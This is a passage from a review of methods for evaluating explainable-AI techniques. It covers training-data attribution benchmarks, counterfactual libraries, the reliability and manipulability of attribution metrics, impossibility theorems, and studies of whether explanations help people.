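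Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues (2024) report in *DualXDA* the results of similar tests that they ran before quanda's release. The table shows their results for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in ten classes. DualView is an early version of their own method.

| Method | Same class | Same subclass | Mislabelled records | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.030 |
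| Influence functions | 0.107 | 0.096 | 0.991 | 0.000 |
| Similarity of gradients | 0.979 | 0.975 | 0.030 | 0.977 |
| Representer Points | 0.763 | 0.300 | 0.499 | 1.000 |
| DualView | 0.979 | 0.663 | 0.709 | 0.758 |

On MNIST, influence functions detect mislabelled digits almost perfectly but do no better than chance at picking out a training digit of the same class as the test image. Yolcu and colleagues point out that the method favours records on which the model makes large errors, which are often mislabelled but may have little to do with a particular test image. The failure isn't general, since influence functions did well on both tests on CIFAR-10, scoring 0.907 for mislabelled records and 0.835 for the same class. Yolcu and colleagues suspect that the small final layer of their MNIST model caused the failure.

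Similarity of gradients scores 0.030 on mislabelled records, far below chance. Reversing its list would put the errors near the top and raise the score to 0.970, so the method does separate good labels from bad ones.

The same-class test measures something close to plausibility. People expect a picture of a 7 to resemble other 7s, but the model may have called it a 7 because of a mislabelled 1 in the training data. A method that returned a random training image with the predicted label would get a perfect score whenever the prediction was correct. *TRAK* (2023) raises a related objection, that the results of tests such as finding mislabelled data may depend too much on the details of the chosen task.

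### Training examples for language models

The current version of quanda has 11 metrics and ready-made benchmarks for images, text classification and GPT-2. Three of the metrics are for fact tracing. When GPT-2 completes a sentence with a fact, the explanation should identify training texts that support it. One of these metrics divides 1 by the position of the first supporting text, so third place scores 1/3. Another trains the model for one more step on the identified texts, then measures how much the probability of the correct completion rises.

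*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) evaluates methods on three jobs for developers of large language models: choosing training data, finding toxic examples and tracing facts. For toxic examples, it hides fewer than 100 unsafe texts among 10,000 harmless ones. Methods do substantially worse on a harder version in which some harmless texts, such as polite refusals of toxic requests, resemble the unsafe ones. For facts, it rewords the supporting texts so that a method can't succeed just by matching words.

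No method was best at every task, and in some cases a simple alternative did as well or better. One such alternative, a language model that classifies texts as toxic, uses no influence scores. Jiao and colleagues therefore question when these scores are necessary.

DATE-LM measures usefulness for a task without human participants, because a program can delete the suspicious records and retrain the model. This doesn't test whether a developer who reads the records would understand the model better. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) also proposes evaluating data attribution methods by how much they improve decisions about training data, but describes explanation as their distinctive benefit. The texts that influenced a model most aren't necessarily the best ones to train it on next, so developers need to know why those texts mattered.

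### Counterfactuals

Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual explanation. If a bank tells an applicant that an income of 30,000 would have secured the loan, an evaluator can change the income to 30,000 and run the model again. The counterfactual is valid if the model now approves the loan. Many different changes are usually valid, so evaluators also measure distance (how much the applicant would have to change) and plausibility (whether the altered record could belong to a real person).

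Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant's income in thousands, minus five for each missed payment, is at least 20. An applicant with an income of 25,000 and two missed payments scores 15 and is refused. To compare changes in different features, the evaluator divides each change by how much that feature typically varies, say 10,000 for income and two for missed payments, and then calculates the straight-line distance from the scaled changes.

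| Altered record | Model's answer | Distance | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 28,000, two missed payments | Refused | 0.30 | Yes |
| Income 27,500, 1.5 missed payments | Approved | 0.35 | No |
| Income 30,000, two missed payments | Approved | 0.50 | Yes |
| Income 25,000, one missed payment | Approved | 0.50 | Yes |
| Income 60,000, two missed payments | Approved | 3.50 | Yes |

The second record is the closest valid one, but it is unrealistic because nobody can miss half a payment. The fourth is realistic but useless as advice because the applicant can't undo a missed payment. Measures of distance and plausibility don't detect this problem, so the evaluator also has to specify which features a person can change.

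Validity covers only part of what fidelity measures. The advice about income is correct, but the applicant can't learn from it that the missed payments lowered the result by ten points. An applicant who wants to know what counted against them would still need an attribution.

CARLA, which Pawelczyk and co-workers released in 2021, is one of the earliest and most widely used libraries for counterfactuals. It already included evaluation measures, so the 2022 inventory lacks counterfactual tests partly because of which libraries the survey covered. *RecourseBench* (2026) criticises CARLA for having parts so interdependent that new metrics and model types are hard to add. RecourseBench separates data, preprocessing, model, explanation method and evaluation into five layers that users can replace individually.

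Furman et al. (2026), in *CEL*, instead criticise CARLA for not fixing the experimental procedure. In the loan example, if one team takes 20,000 as the typical variation in income, the distance of the third record falls from 0.50 to 0.25, although the advice is the same. CEL standardises such choices and covers counterfactuals for groups and for a whole model as well as for individuals. That makes it the better starting point for comparing methods, while RecourseBench suits people who want to test their own metric. Both are from mid-2026 and come from teams with an interest in pointing out CARLA's faults, so their advantages still need independent confirmation.

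A third library, RobustX, measures whether a counterfactual remains valid when the model or the data changes. This matters if, for example, an applicant spends a year raising their income as the counterfactual suggested and the bank retrains its model in the meantime.

### Rules and concepts

The libraries for text and training examples have no metrics for rules or concepts. Measuring how often a rule agrees with the model needs no library, but the result can mislead. If a model approves 900 of 1,000 applicants, a rule that approves everyone scores 90%, and a rule that agrees with the model on 930 applicants scores only three points higher. Agreement on the refused applicants is more informative.

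Explanations that use concepts such as "striped" require two tests. The first uses labelled images to check that what the method calls "striped" corresponds to stripes. The second suppresses the concept inside the model and measures whether "zebra" becomes less likely. A method can pass the first test and fail the second, because a model may detect stripes without using them to recognise zebras.

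### Which qualities carry over

Measures of brevity are the easiest to adapt to other types of explanation, because developers only have to decide what to count. Measuring fidelity requires a new experiment for each type, because the experiment has to test what that type of explanation is meant to show.

| Type of explanation | Test of fidelity | Measure of brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Word scores | Remove or weaken the words | How few words have high scores |
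| Influential training examples | Retrain on subsets | How few records have high scores |
| Counterfactuals | Run the model on the altered input | How few features change |
| Decision rules | Compare the rule's answers with the model's | How few conditions the rule has |

Robustness is harder to transfer to text than either, because a word can't be altered slightly the way a pixel can, and EvalxNLP has no robustness metric. Explanations that consist of training examples can vary too little from one input to another, so quanda checks that different test images receive different explanations.

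Plausibility means agreement with human annotators when the explanation is a set of word scores, and resemblance to real data when it is a counterfactual. A table that listed both under one heading would group unrelated measurements together.

### Explanations written in words

EvalxNLP can produce written explanations, but it doesn't score them. A language model, by default a version of Llama 3.3, turns the attribution scores into a paragraph for non-experts. Dhaini and colleagues don't ask it why the classifier made its decision, because its answer might be made up. The paragraph can still describe the scores incorrectly. Twenty people rated the library's usability above 3 out of 5 on every criterion, but that was before this feature existed.

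The length of a written explanation is easy to measure, but robustness is hard to measure because two sentences can differ in every word and still give the same reason. Fidelity is easier to test when the explanation is specific. An evaluator can test "The review is positive because it praises the acting" by deleting the praise and running the model again, but "The review is positive because its tone is warm" doesn't identify any particular text to delete.

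A planted behaviour, such as the trigger word in XAI-Units' small language model, would avoid this difficulty, because a correct written explanation of the model's fixed response would have to mention the trigger. A program could search the explanation for that word, but it would also accept "the trigger word had no effect", so a person or another language model would still have to read the explanation.

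## Checks on the metrics themselves

A score from one of these libraries depends on the software, the metric and the metric's settings as well as on the explanation. Several research groups have measured how much these other factors matter, mostly with feature attributions for image classifiers.

### One metric in four programs

Le and colleagues used four implementations of the infidelity metric to score three explanations of the same prediction, for one handwritten digit from MNIST. Infidelity compares the change in output that an attribution implies with the actual change. One implementation was the inventors' own code, and the other three came from libraries. All four ran with their default settings.

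| Program | Integrated Gradients | GradientShap | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |

Le and colleagues attribute the differences to the programs' default perturbations. The formula squares the error, so larger perturbations produce larger scores. In the four-feature example, lowering one feature at a time by 1 gives explanation B an infidelity of 0.5, and lowering one at a time by 2 gives it an infidelity of 2. Lowering all four features by 1 at once gives an infidelity of 0, because the errors in the two swapped scores cancel out. So the perturbation also determines which errors the metric can detect.

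All four programs ranked the methods in the same order, but the gaps between the methods' scores varied. Saliency's score was 216 times that of Integrated Gradients in Quantus and 1.3 times in Captum.

One image is enough to prove that scores from different programs aren't comparable, but it is very weak evidence that rankings generally stay the same across programs. This is especially so because Saliency's explanation was visibly noisier than the other two, which made it easy to rank last.

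Users of the same library can also compute different things under the same name. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) changed several of Quantus's defaults. For infidelity, it replaced square patches of the image and rescaled each explanation to best fit the model's output. With that rescaling, explanation C, which doubles every correct score, would have a perfect infidelity of 0 instead of 3.31. The change is reasonable if only the relative sizes of the scores matter, but a reader who sees only "infidelity, computed with Quantus" can't know about it.

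### How often metrics agree

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduced LATEC, a benchmark that compares 17 explanation methods on 20 metrics. Eleven of the metrics measure fidelity, six robustness and three complexity. The benchmark covers images, 3D scans and point clouds, with three datasets and three model architectures for each.

Klein and colleagues ranked the explanation methods by each metric, then tested whether each method's ranks varied significantly less across metrics than random ranks would. On images, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases about KernelSHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, but in only about 27% of cases about Occlusion, Input x Gradient, ScoreCAM and DeepLIFT. Random ranks would pass the test about 10% of the time at the significance level used.

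These are some of the fidelity ranks for images, where 1 is the best and 17 the worst.

| Method | Faithfulness correlation | Pixel Flipping | Deletion | IROF | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| LIME | 14 | 17 | 17 | 12 | 10 |
| Occlusion | 2 | 16 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| LRP Attention | 16 | 1 | 6 | 16 | 1 |

The last four metrics all remove the top-ranked features, yet LRP Attention comes first on two of them and next to last on another. Part of this disagreement may arise because LRP Attention works only on attention-based networks, one of the three architectures, whereas the other methods' ranks combine results from all three. But Occlusion runs on all three, and its ranks still range from 2 to 16.

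Close agreement between metrics can also be misleading. For three-dimensional scans, faithfulness correlation and two related metrics produce the same ranking of all 17 methods. Long stretches of that ranking follow the order in which the paper lists the methods, so many of the methods were probably tied. Treating the three metrics as independent evidence would overstate the agreement.

The three complexity metrics also agree almost perfectly on images, but Klein and colleagues distrust the result. The metrics don't account for where the pixels are, so they score a few scattered pixels as less complex than one compact region. GradCAM's smooth patches therefore score as complex, although Klein and colleagues found them more localised and less noisy than other heatmaps.

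*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) reports better agreement between metrics for models that process the text, layout and appearance of documents. The study covered 13 explanation methods, 17 metrics, eight datasets and four models. Several fidelity and complexity metrics agreed moderately or strongly, but Saifullah and colleagues judged Infidelity and Monotonicity unreliable. Occlusion, which replaces parts of the input and records how the output changes, scored as the most faithful method overall, but tests that remove parts of the input tend to favour methods of this kind.

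Researchers also disagree about whether rankings of explanation methods hold for other models. Klein and colleagues found that rankings usually held across datasets and architectures within one type of data, but not across types. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) found that rankings differed greatly across models, datasets and test procedures, and were consistent only across training stages of the same model. ROAD had made rankings more consistent in its inventors' experiments, but it did no better than simple baselines on this wider range of models and data. Someone choosing a method for a new model should therefore repeat the comparison on that model.

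### MetaQuantus

Agreement between metrics can't establish which of them is right. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) instead test each metric separately. Their software, MetaQuantus, checks in three steps whether a metric's scores stay the same after a tiny change to the input or the model and get worse after a disruptive one, as they should.

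1. Change the input or the model. A minor change leaves the predicted class the same, such as noise of at most 0.001 per pixel. A disruptive change alters the predicted class, such as noise of up to 1 per pixel. For the model, MetaQuantus multiplies every learned number by a random factor close to 1 or, for a disruptive change, by one that varies widely.
2. Recompute the explanations and their scores, and compare them with the originals in two ways. A statistical test gives a p-value, which is high when the old and new scores are hard to tell apart. A ranking check records how often explanation methods keep their rank after a minor change, and how often the score gets worse after a disruptive one.
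3. Average the four results, after subtracting the p-value for disruptive changes from 1 so that higher is always better.

In one ImageNet test, Pixel Flipping scored 0.515, 1.000, 0.719 and 0.863, an average of 0.774. The table gives the ImageNet results for all ten metrics, averaged over changes to the input and to the model.

| Metric | Overall score | Ranks kept after minor changes | Scores worse after disruptive changes |
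|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Flipping | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Model parameter randomisation | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Sparseness | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Max-Sensitivity | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Random Logit | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Relevance Mass Accuracy | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Complexity | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Pointing Game | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
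| Faithfulness correlation | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

A metric that returned random numbers would have p-values averaging 0.5, and its scores would get worse after a disruptive change half the time. Each of the three explanation methods used here would keep its rank a third of the time. The overall score would be about 0.46, so faithfulness correlation did hardly better than chance. Hedström and colleagues conclude that fidelity metrics rank methods inconsistently, but the best and worst metrics in the table are both fidelity metrics.

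The Pointing Game rarely reacts to disruption. Hedström and colleagues attribute this to its weakness with large objects. Scores rose on a dataset with smaller objects, which supports this explanation.

Some low scores reflect the assumptions of MetaQuantus more than a fault in the metric. In one of the two tests, disruption changed Max-Sensitivity's scores in every run, but almost always improved them. This can happen if a scrambled model gives steady explanations, which a robustness metric should score well. The same problem affects fidelity metrics. Scrambling the coefficients of the four-feature model leaves infidelity at 0, because the gradient still describes the new model perfectly. Under MetaQuantus, that correct result would count as a failure to react.

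Hedström and colleagues stress that a reliable metric may not be valid. It can respond to both kinds of change as expected and still measure something other than what its name suggests. Their experiments cover only image classifiers.

### Choosing the settings that give the desired result

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, searched for settings that would make a chosen explanation method win a removal test. They used only options common in the literature, which gave 18 combinations: three sizes for the groups of pixels removed, three ways of replacing the pixels (two kinds of noise, or blurring), and attributions either rescaled or not.

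The methods are ranked by metric score, with lower scores being better. On MNIST, changing only the replacement from uniform noise to blurring moved LRP from last place to first. LRP passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. On a set of small chest X-rays, the search could put any of the three methods first.

| Settings | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting settings | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
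| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

A reader who saw only one row would have no reason to be suspicious, because every setting has a precedent. Researchers can also mislead readers unintentionally by trying several settings and keeping the one under which their own method does well.

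Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every setting and averaging the ranks. On ImageNet, Saliency ranked first under the starting settings and in all three searches, but its average rank was the worst of the three methods. It must therefore have ranked lower under many other settings, a weakness the searches missed. Averaging requires much more computation, and someone still has to choose which settings to include. The result may also be inconclusive. Over all four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29 and KernelSHAP 0.31, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.31.

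Møller and colleagues took a simpler precaution and ran their insertion and deletion tests with two kinds of perturbation. Another approach is to design a metric that depends less on the baseline, such as SRG, which its inventors tested on six explanation methods. Picard and colleagues tested SRG with more methods and baselines and found that it didn't fully stabilise the ranking of methods.

Besides manipulating the settings, developers can optimise explanations for a metric without making them any truer to the model, as Seth and Sankarapu (2025) warn in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*. An extreme case is Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong attribution that can outscore the best real methods on existing metrics, according to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025).

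### What the impossibility theorems cover

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines the explanations themselves. Its main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Complete methods obey the sum rule that Quantus also tests. A method is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

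For example, two models might each use one feature, an applicant's income in tens of thousands. The applicant's income is 5 and the baseline is 0. The first model's output equals the income. The second's starts at 0, rises by 2 per unit up to an income of 3, then falls by 0.5 per unit. Both models output 5 for the applicant and 0 for the baseline, so a complete method must give income an attribution of 5 in both cases. Yet a slightly higher income would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

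Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two kinds of behaviour near an input, provided that the possible models include simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks do. If someone uses only the attribution to decide which behaviour a model has, the worst-case probabilities of recognising each behaviour correctly add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

The theorem doesn't rule out better results on models people train in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used each feature's attribution to predict whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the model's output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME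 sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images.

None of this proves that fidelity metrics are wrong. In the income example, an attribution of 5 correctly predicts the effect of replacing the income with the baseline, so a removal test rightly gives it a perfect score for both models. But that score isn't evidence that the attribution is useful for advising the applicant. A metric based on small changes, such as OpenXAI's PGI, comes closer to testing this, though it ignores the direction of the change.

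The exceptions include linear models, whose behaviour all the methods recover exactly, and very small changes to the input of any smooth model, for which the gradient is reliable. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. They estimate that for ten features and a model whose output changes no faster than its input, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of relevant sensitivities without a false alarm. A bank with one specific question about its model could therefore run this test instead of computing an attribution.

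*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, and the proof has been checked in Lean, a proof checker. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of features in order). Suppose two equally accurate models predict loan defaults, one mainly from monthly income and the other mainly from annual income. Faithful rankings of the two models must differ, so they aren't stable. A ranking that stays the same must misdescribe one model or leave the two features tied.

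Stability here means that the ranking stays the same when the model is retrained. The libraries' robustness metrics mostly change the input and keep the model fixed, so the theorem doesn't imply that their fidelity and robustness scores must conflict. For a linear model, for example, the gradient scores perfectly on both.

### Remedies and their weaknesses

The simplest remedy is better reporting. Le and colleagues ask researchers to state the library, its version and all the settings. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a good example, specifies 50 random perturbations for infidelity, with a standard deviation 0.2 times that of the data, and gives similar details for the other metrics. Reporting lets others repeat a test, but it doesn't make the settings right, and every chest X-ray result above would meet this requirement.

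Using several metrics gives some protection against a single bad one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using a diverse set and reporting any disagreements. LATEC publishes the mean, median and spread of each method's ranks. By these measures, Expected Gradients was consistently among the best methods for fidelity and robustness, although none of the 18 earlier studies that Klein and colleagues reviewed had evaluated it. But several metrics may share a flaw, as most removal tests do, and an average gives an unreliable metric the same weight as a good one. Agreement on fidelity also would not establish that an explanation is useful, because fidelity metrics predicted usefulness poorly in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025).

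*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) attributes disagreement between metrics to different definitions of fidelity. The definitions differ in what an explanation claims about the model, which comparisons test that claim, and how the results are combined. For example, "Income was the main reason" could mean that a small rise in income would have changed the decision, or that income lowered the applicant's score, relative to a typical applicant's, more than anything else did. An auditor who settles on one meaning can discard metrics that test the other. This approach seems the most promising remedy because it explains many conflicts that averaging the metrics would hide, but it can't resolve conflicts caused by faulty code or unfamiliar inputs.

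In May 2026, Gipiškis and Kurasova proposed a standard card for recording such choices. It covers a metric's assumptions and known failures, the level of evaluation (from formulas to experts doing real tasks), and what to do when metrics conflict. In their sample card for the deletion test, they advise trusting deletion over insertion when the aim is to find features the model can't do without. To encourage adoption, they suggest adding the card to conferences' reproducibility checklists, starting with workshops, and having language models draft the factual fields.

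Gipiškis and Kurasova acknowledge that the card can't settle which qualities explanations should have, or whether two papers mean the same thing by fidelity. The card also describes a metric in general and has no field for the software version or settings of a particular run, so it wouldn't have prevented the infidelity discrepancies. It also has no field for whether high or low scores are better. The sample card gets the direction wrong in its warning that a method could gain a "high" deletion score by making the model's confidence collapse, since a collapse makes the area under the curve small.

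## Studies with people: are the explanations useful?

Checks such as MetaQuantus and LATEC can't establish whether an explanation helps the person who reads it. That takes an experiment with participants.

### How researchers measure usefulness

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed measuring simulatability by showing participants an explanation and asking them to predict the model's output. But many explanations reveal that output. LIME's, for instance, include an estimate of the model's probability. Later experiments therefore show participants explanations only while they are learning about the model, then test them on new inputs without explanations.

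Participants can also score well without understanding the model. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who ignores it and gives the true answer will predict it correctly 90% of the time. Careful experimenters therefore include many inputs on which the model is wrong. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, who ran a study with 69 participants, also warn that traditional ways of scoring such predictions can mislead.

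In an error-catching task, participants see the input, the model's answer and the explanation, and decide whether the answer is right. In a joint decision, they decide for themselves, for example, whether an applicant is a good credit risk, with the model's prediction as advice. The researcher then compares their accuracy with that of people alone and of the model alone. If the answer is yes or no, participants can go wrong only by accepting a wrong prediction (over-reliance) or rejecting a right one (under-reliance).

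In questionnaires, participants rate how far they agree with statements such as "I trust the system's predictions". One such questionnaire, the XAI Experience Quality Scale (XEQ), covers learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement (Makridis, Koukos and colleagues, 2025, *VirtualXAI*).

High ratings are not always a good sign. An explanation that makes every prediction look well founded will also raise trust in the wrong ones, so people will catch fewer errors. In a 2025 experiment by Kim and co-workers, explanations made people rely more on a language model's responses, but sources and inconsistent explanations made them rely less on incorrect responses. The experiment appears in Prolific's *Explainable Ai Xai*, a list of studies that used the recruitment company's participants.

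### Predicting a model from its explanations

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used the Adult Income data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The main test had four steps:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the true label and the model's prediction, but no explanation.
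2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They returned to the 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the model's output for the same new inputs again.

In a second test, which measured counterfactual simulation, participants predicted how the model would respond to an altered version of an input.

Hase and Bansal compared LIME with rules, prototypes, step-by-step edits that change the prediction, and a composite of all these methods. On the income data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 percentage points (margin of error 8.83) from an average of 70.74%. Prototypes raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.53 points (margin of error 8.55). No other gain was statistically significant, and no method clearly helped with the film reviews.

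The evidence is modest even for the two successes. Hase and Bansal report 20 comparisons, and about one in 20 would reach their significance level by chance. Accuracy could also have risen through practice, because everyone took the test without explanations first. Practice probably made little difference, since the composite explanations added only 0.33 points on the income data under the same procedure.

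The students also rated how well each explanation revealed the reasons for the model's behaviour. These ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped on the counterfactual test. The composite was among the best-rated explanations, although it did not clearly improve accuracy.

### Trust and accuracy in credit decisions

In *OpenHEXAI*, Ma, Lai and colleagues (2024) found a sharper conflict between ratings and performance. They divided 371 lay people into 12 groups of about 30. Half the groups judged applicants from German Credit, and the other half predicted whether released prisoners would reoffend. Each participant made 20 decisions. The table gives the results for German Credit, with ratings from 1 to 5.

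| What participants saw | Accuracy | Trust in the predictions | Clarity of the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's data only | 49.7% | – | – |
| Data and prediction | 62.4% | 3.27 | – |
| Data, prediction and LIME | 60.2% | 3.57 | 3.90 |
| Data, prediction and SHAP | 75.8% | 3.42 | 3.58 |
| Data, prediction and SmoothGrad | 55.2% | 3.53 | 3.43 |
| Data, prediction and Integrated Gradients | 73.7% | 2.90 | 3.20 |

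For LIME and Integrated Gradients, the questionnaire ratings do not match the accuracy results, although Ma and colleagues write that the questionnaire generally supports their other results. LIME has the highest ratings for trust and clarity, yet participants who saw it were slightly less accurate than those who saw only the prediction. Participants trusted the predictions least when they saw Integrated Gradients, which raised accuracy by 11 points. With about 30 people in each group, small differences in the ratings may be due to chance, but the gap in trust between LIME and Integrated Gradients is fairly large.

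SHAP helped mainly by reducing under-reliance. With SHAP, participants rejected a correct prediction in 4.4% of decisions, compared with 14.3% without explanations. They accepted a wrong prediction in 19.8%, compared with 23.4%.

The model alone was right 67.5% of the time, so the SHAP and Integrated Gradients groups did better than both the model and unaided people. But about 70% of the applicants in German Credit are good risks, so approving everyone would also have beaten the model. The other four groups did worse than that rule. On the prisoner data, all six groups scored between 52.8% and 58.0%, below the model's 59.5%, and the explanations had no clear effect.

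OpenHEXAI takes its explanation methods from OpenXAI, so its results with people can be roughly compared with OpenXAI's automatic scores. LIME and Integrated Gradients have similar PGI scores for OpenXAI's German Credit neural network, but in OpenHEXAI's tests with people, Integrated Gradients scored 13.5 points higher than LIME. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two projects may have used differently trained models.

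### Do automatic scores predict human performance?

Three experiments with image classifiers compared automatic scores with human performance directly.

Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, showed 62 people partly hidden faces and asked whether each was happy or angry. They revealed only the pixels that an explanation ranked highest, starting at 5% of the image and rising to 60%. For the automatic score, they gave the same images to the model, as in a sufficiency test. People were consistently most accurate with Guided Backpropagation, followed by LRP and then plain gradients. The ranking based on the model's accuracy was not stable, and plain gradients sometimes came first.

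Participants judged the face rather than the model, so the result is weaker evidence about explanations than it appears. A filter that kept the outlines of the eyes and mouth might have helped them just as much without any access to the model. The experiment shows that people and the model need different pixels to recognise an emotion, but not which explanation best helps someone understand the model.

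In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. The classifier had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and made ordinary mistakes on another third. The researchers had subtly altered the final third to make the classifier mislabel them. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence in its label, and most also saw one type of explanation.

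| What participants saw besides the confidence score | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most prominent object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images with the predicted label | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the similar images helped most and GradCAM hardly helped. For dog breeds, no explanation improved accuracy, and both the similar images and Extremal Perturbation made it significantly worse. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that heatmaps often highlight a broad part of the dog's body without identifying the feature that matters, while the similar images may show a nearly identical breed. In a smaller test with 11 machine-learning researchers, accuracy on ImageNet was also higher with similar images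 (76.7%) than with GradCAM (68.0%).

The results change when Nguyen and colleagues weight the ordinary photographs by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. Accepting or rejecting the classifier's labels automatically, by a confidence threshold, was then right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and those with heatmaps up to 88.8%. Part of the improvement over the automatic method therefore came from people's own knowledge of everyday objects, not from any explanation.

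Nguyen and colleagues then compared people's accuracy with three localisation scores, including the Pointing Game. The correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The scores measure plausibility, so these correlations aren't evidence about fidelity. The comparison also covered only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the right response was always to accept the label. It therefore can't show whether well-placed heatmaps help people catch errors.

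The most direct test of fidelity scores comes from Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people online, and 723 passed the screening. Participants learned to predict one of three classifiers:

- One distinguished huskies from wolves, but relied on backgrounds such as snow or grass.
- One distinguished two plant families by their leaves, a task too hard for most lay people.
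- One often confused kit foxes with red foxes in ImageNet.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Most groups also saw explanations while studying, but nobody saw them during the test. Each person saw only one type of explanation or none, which avoids the practice problem in Hase and Bansal's design.

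The usefulness score is a group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the group without explanations, so a score of 1 means no benefit. In the last husky round, for example, the GradCAM group was 84.1% accurate and the group without explanations was 62.9% accurate, which gives a score of 1.34. The table summarises all three rounds.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
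| Heatmap made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient x Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

GradCAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly helped people predict the husky classifier's outputs. Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did the same for the leaf classifier, but no method helped with the fox classifier.

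Colin and colleagues compared these results with each method's score on the deletion test. The relationship was weak and, if anything, negative. Some of the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. They suggest that focusing on fidelity may make explanations less useful, but their data are too limited to establish this, because they tested six methods and found benefits on only two tasks. The deletion test also has known flaws, so the result may mean that the test measures fidelity badly rather than that fidelity is unimportant. *Sparks of Explainability* reached a similar conclusion in 2025, but it isn't independent support because it is the thesis of Thomas Fel, who co-led this experiment.

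Another reason why even a perfectly faithful heatmap might not help is that participants had to learn a rule that applied to new images, whereas the deletion test checks whether the highlighted pixels affected one prediction. If a heatmap highlights a fox's ear, the viewer still doesn't know whether the classifier responded to its length, width or colour. Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The correlation was strong, but the three tasks also differed in many other ways.

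They also measured how complex the heatmaps were by how well JPEG compressed them. For huskies, simpler heatmaps were more useful, and GradCAM's were both the simplest and the most useful. For leaves, the pattern was inconclusive. Klein and colleagues found that the usual complexity metrics rate GradCAM's heatmaps as complex, so a better measure of brevity might predict usefulness on some tasks.

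So far, fidelity scores have not predicted how much explanations help people. The evidence is limited mostly to removal tests on heatmaps, but it is enough to reject the assumption that the method with the best fidelity score will also be the most useful.

### How few papers test with people

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of the research database Scopus that found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 used terms for human evaluation in the title or abstract. Sixteen were off topic, and 128 of the remaining 237 had tested an explanation method with people. Those 128 are 0.7% of all the papers found.

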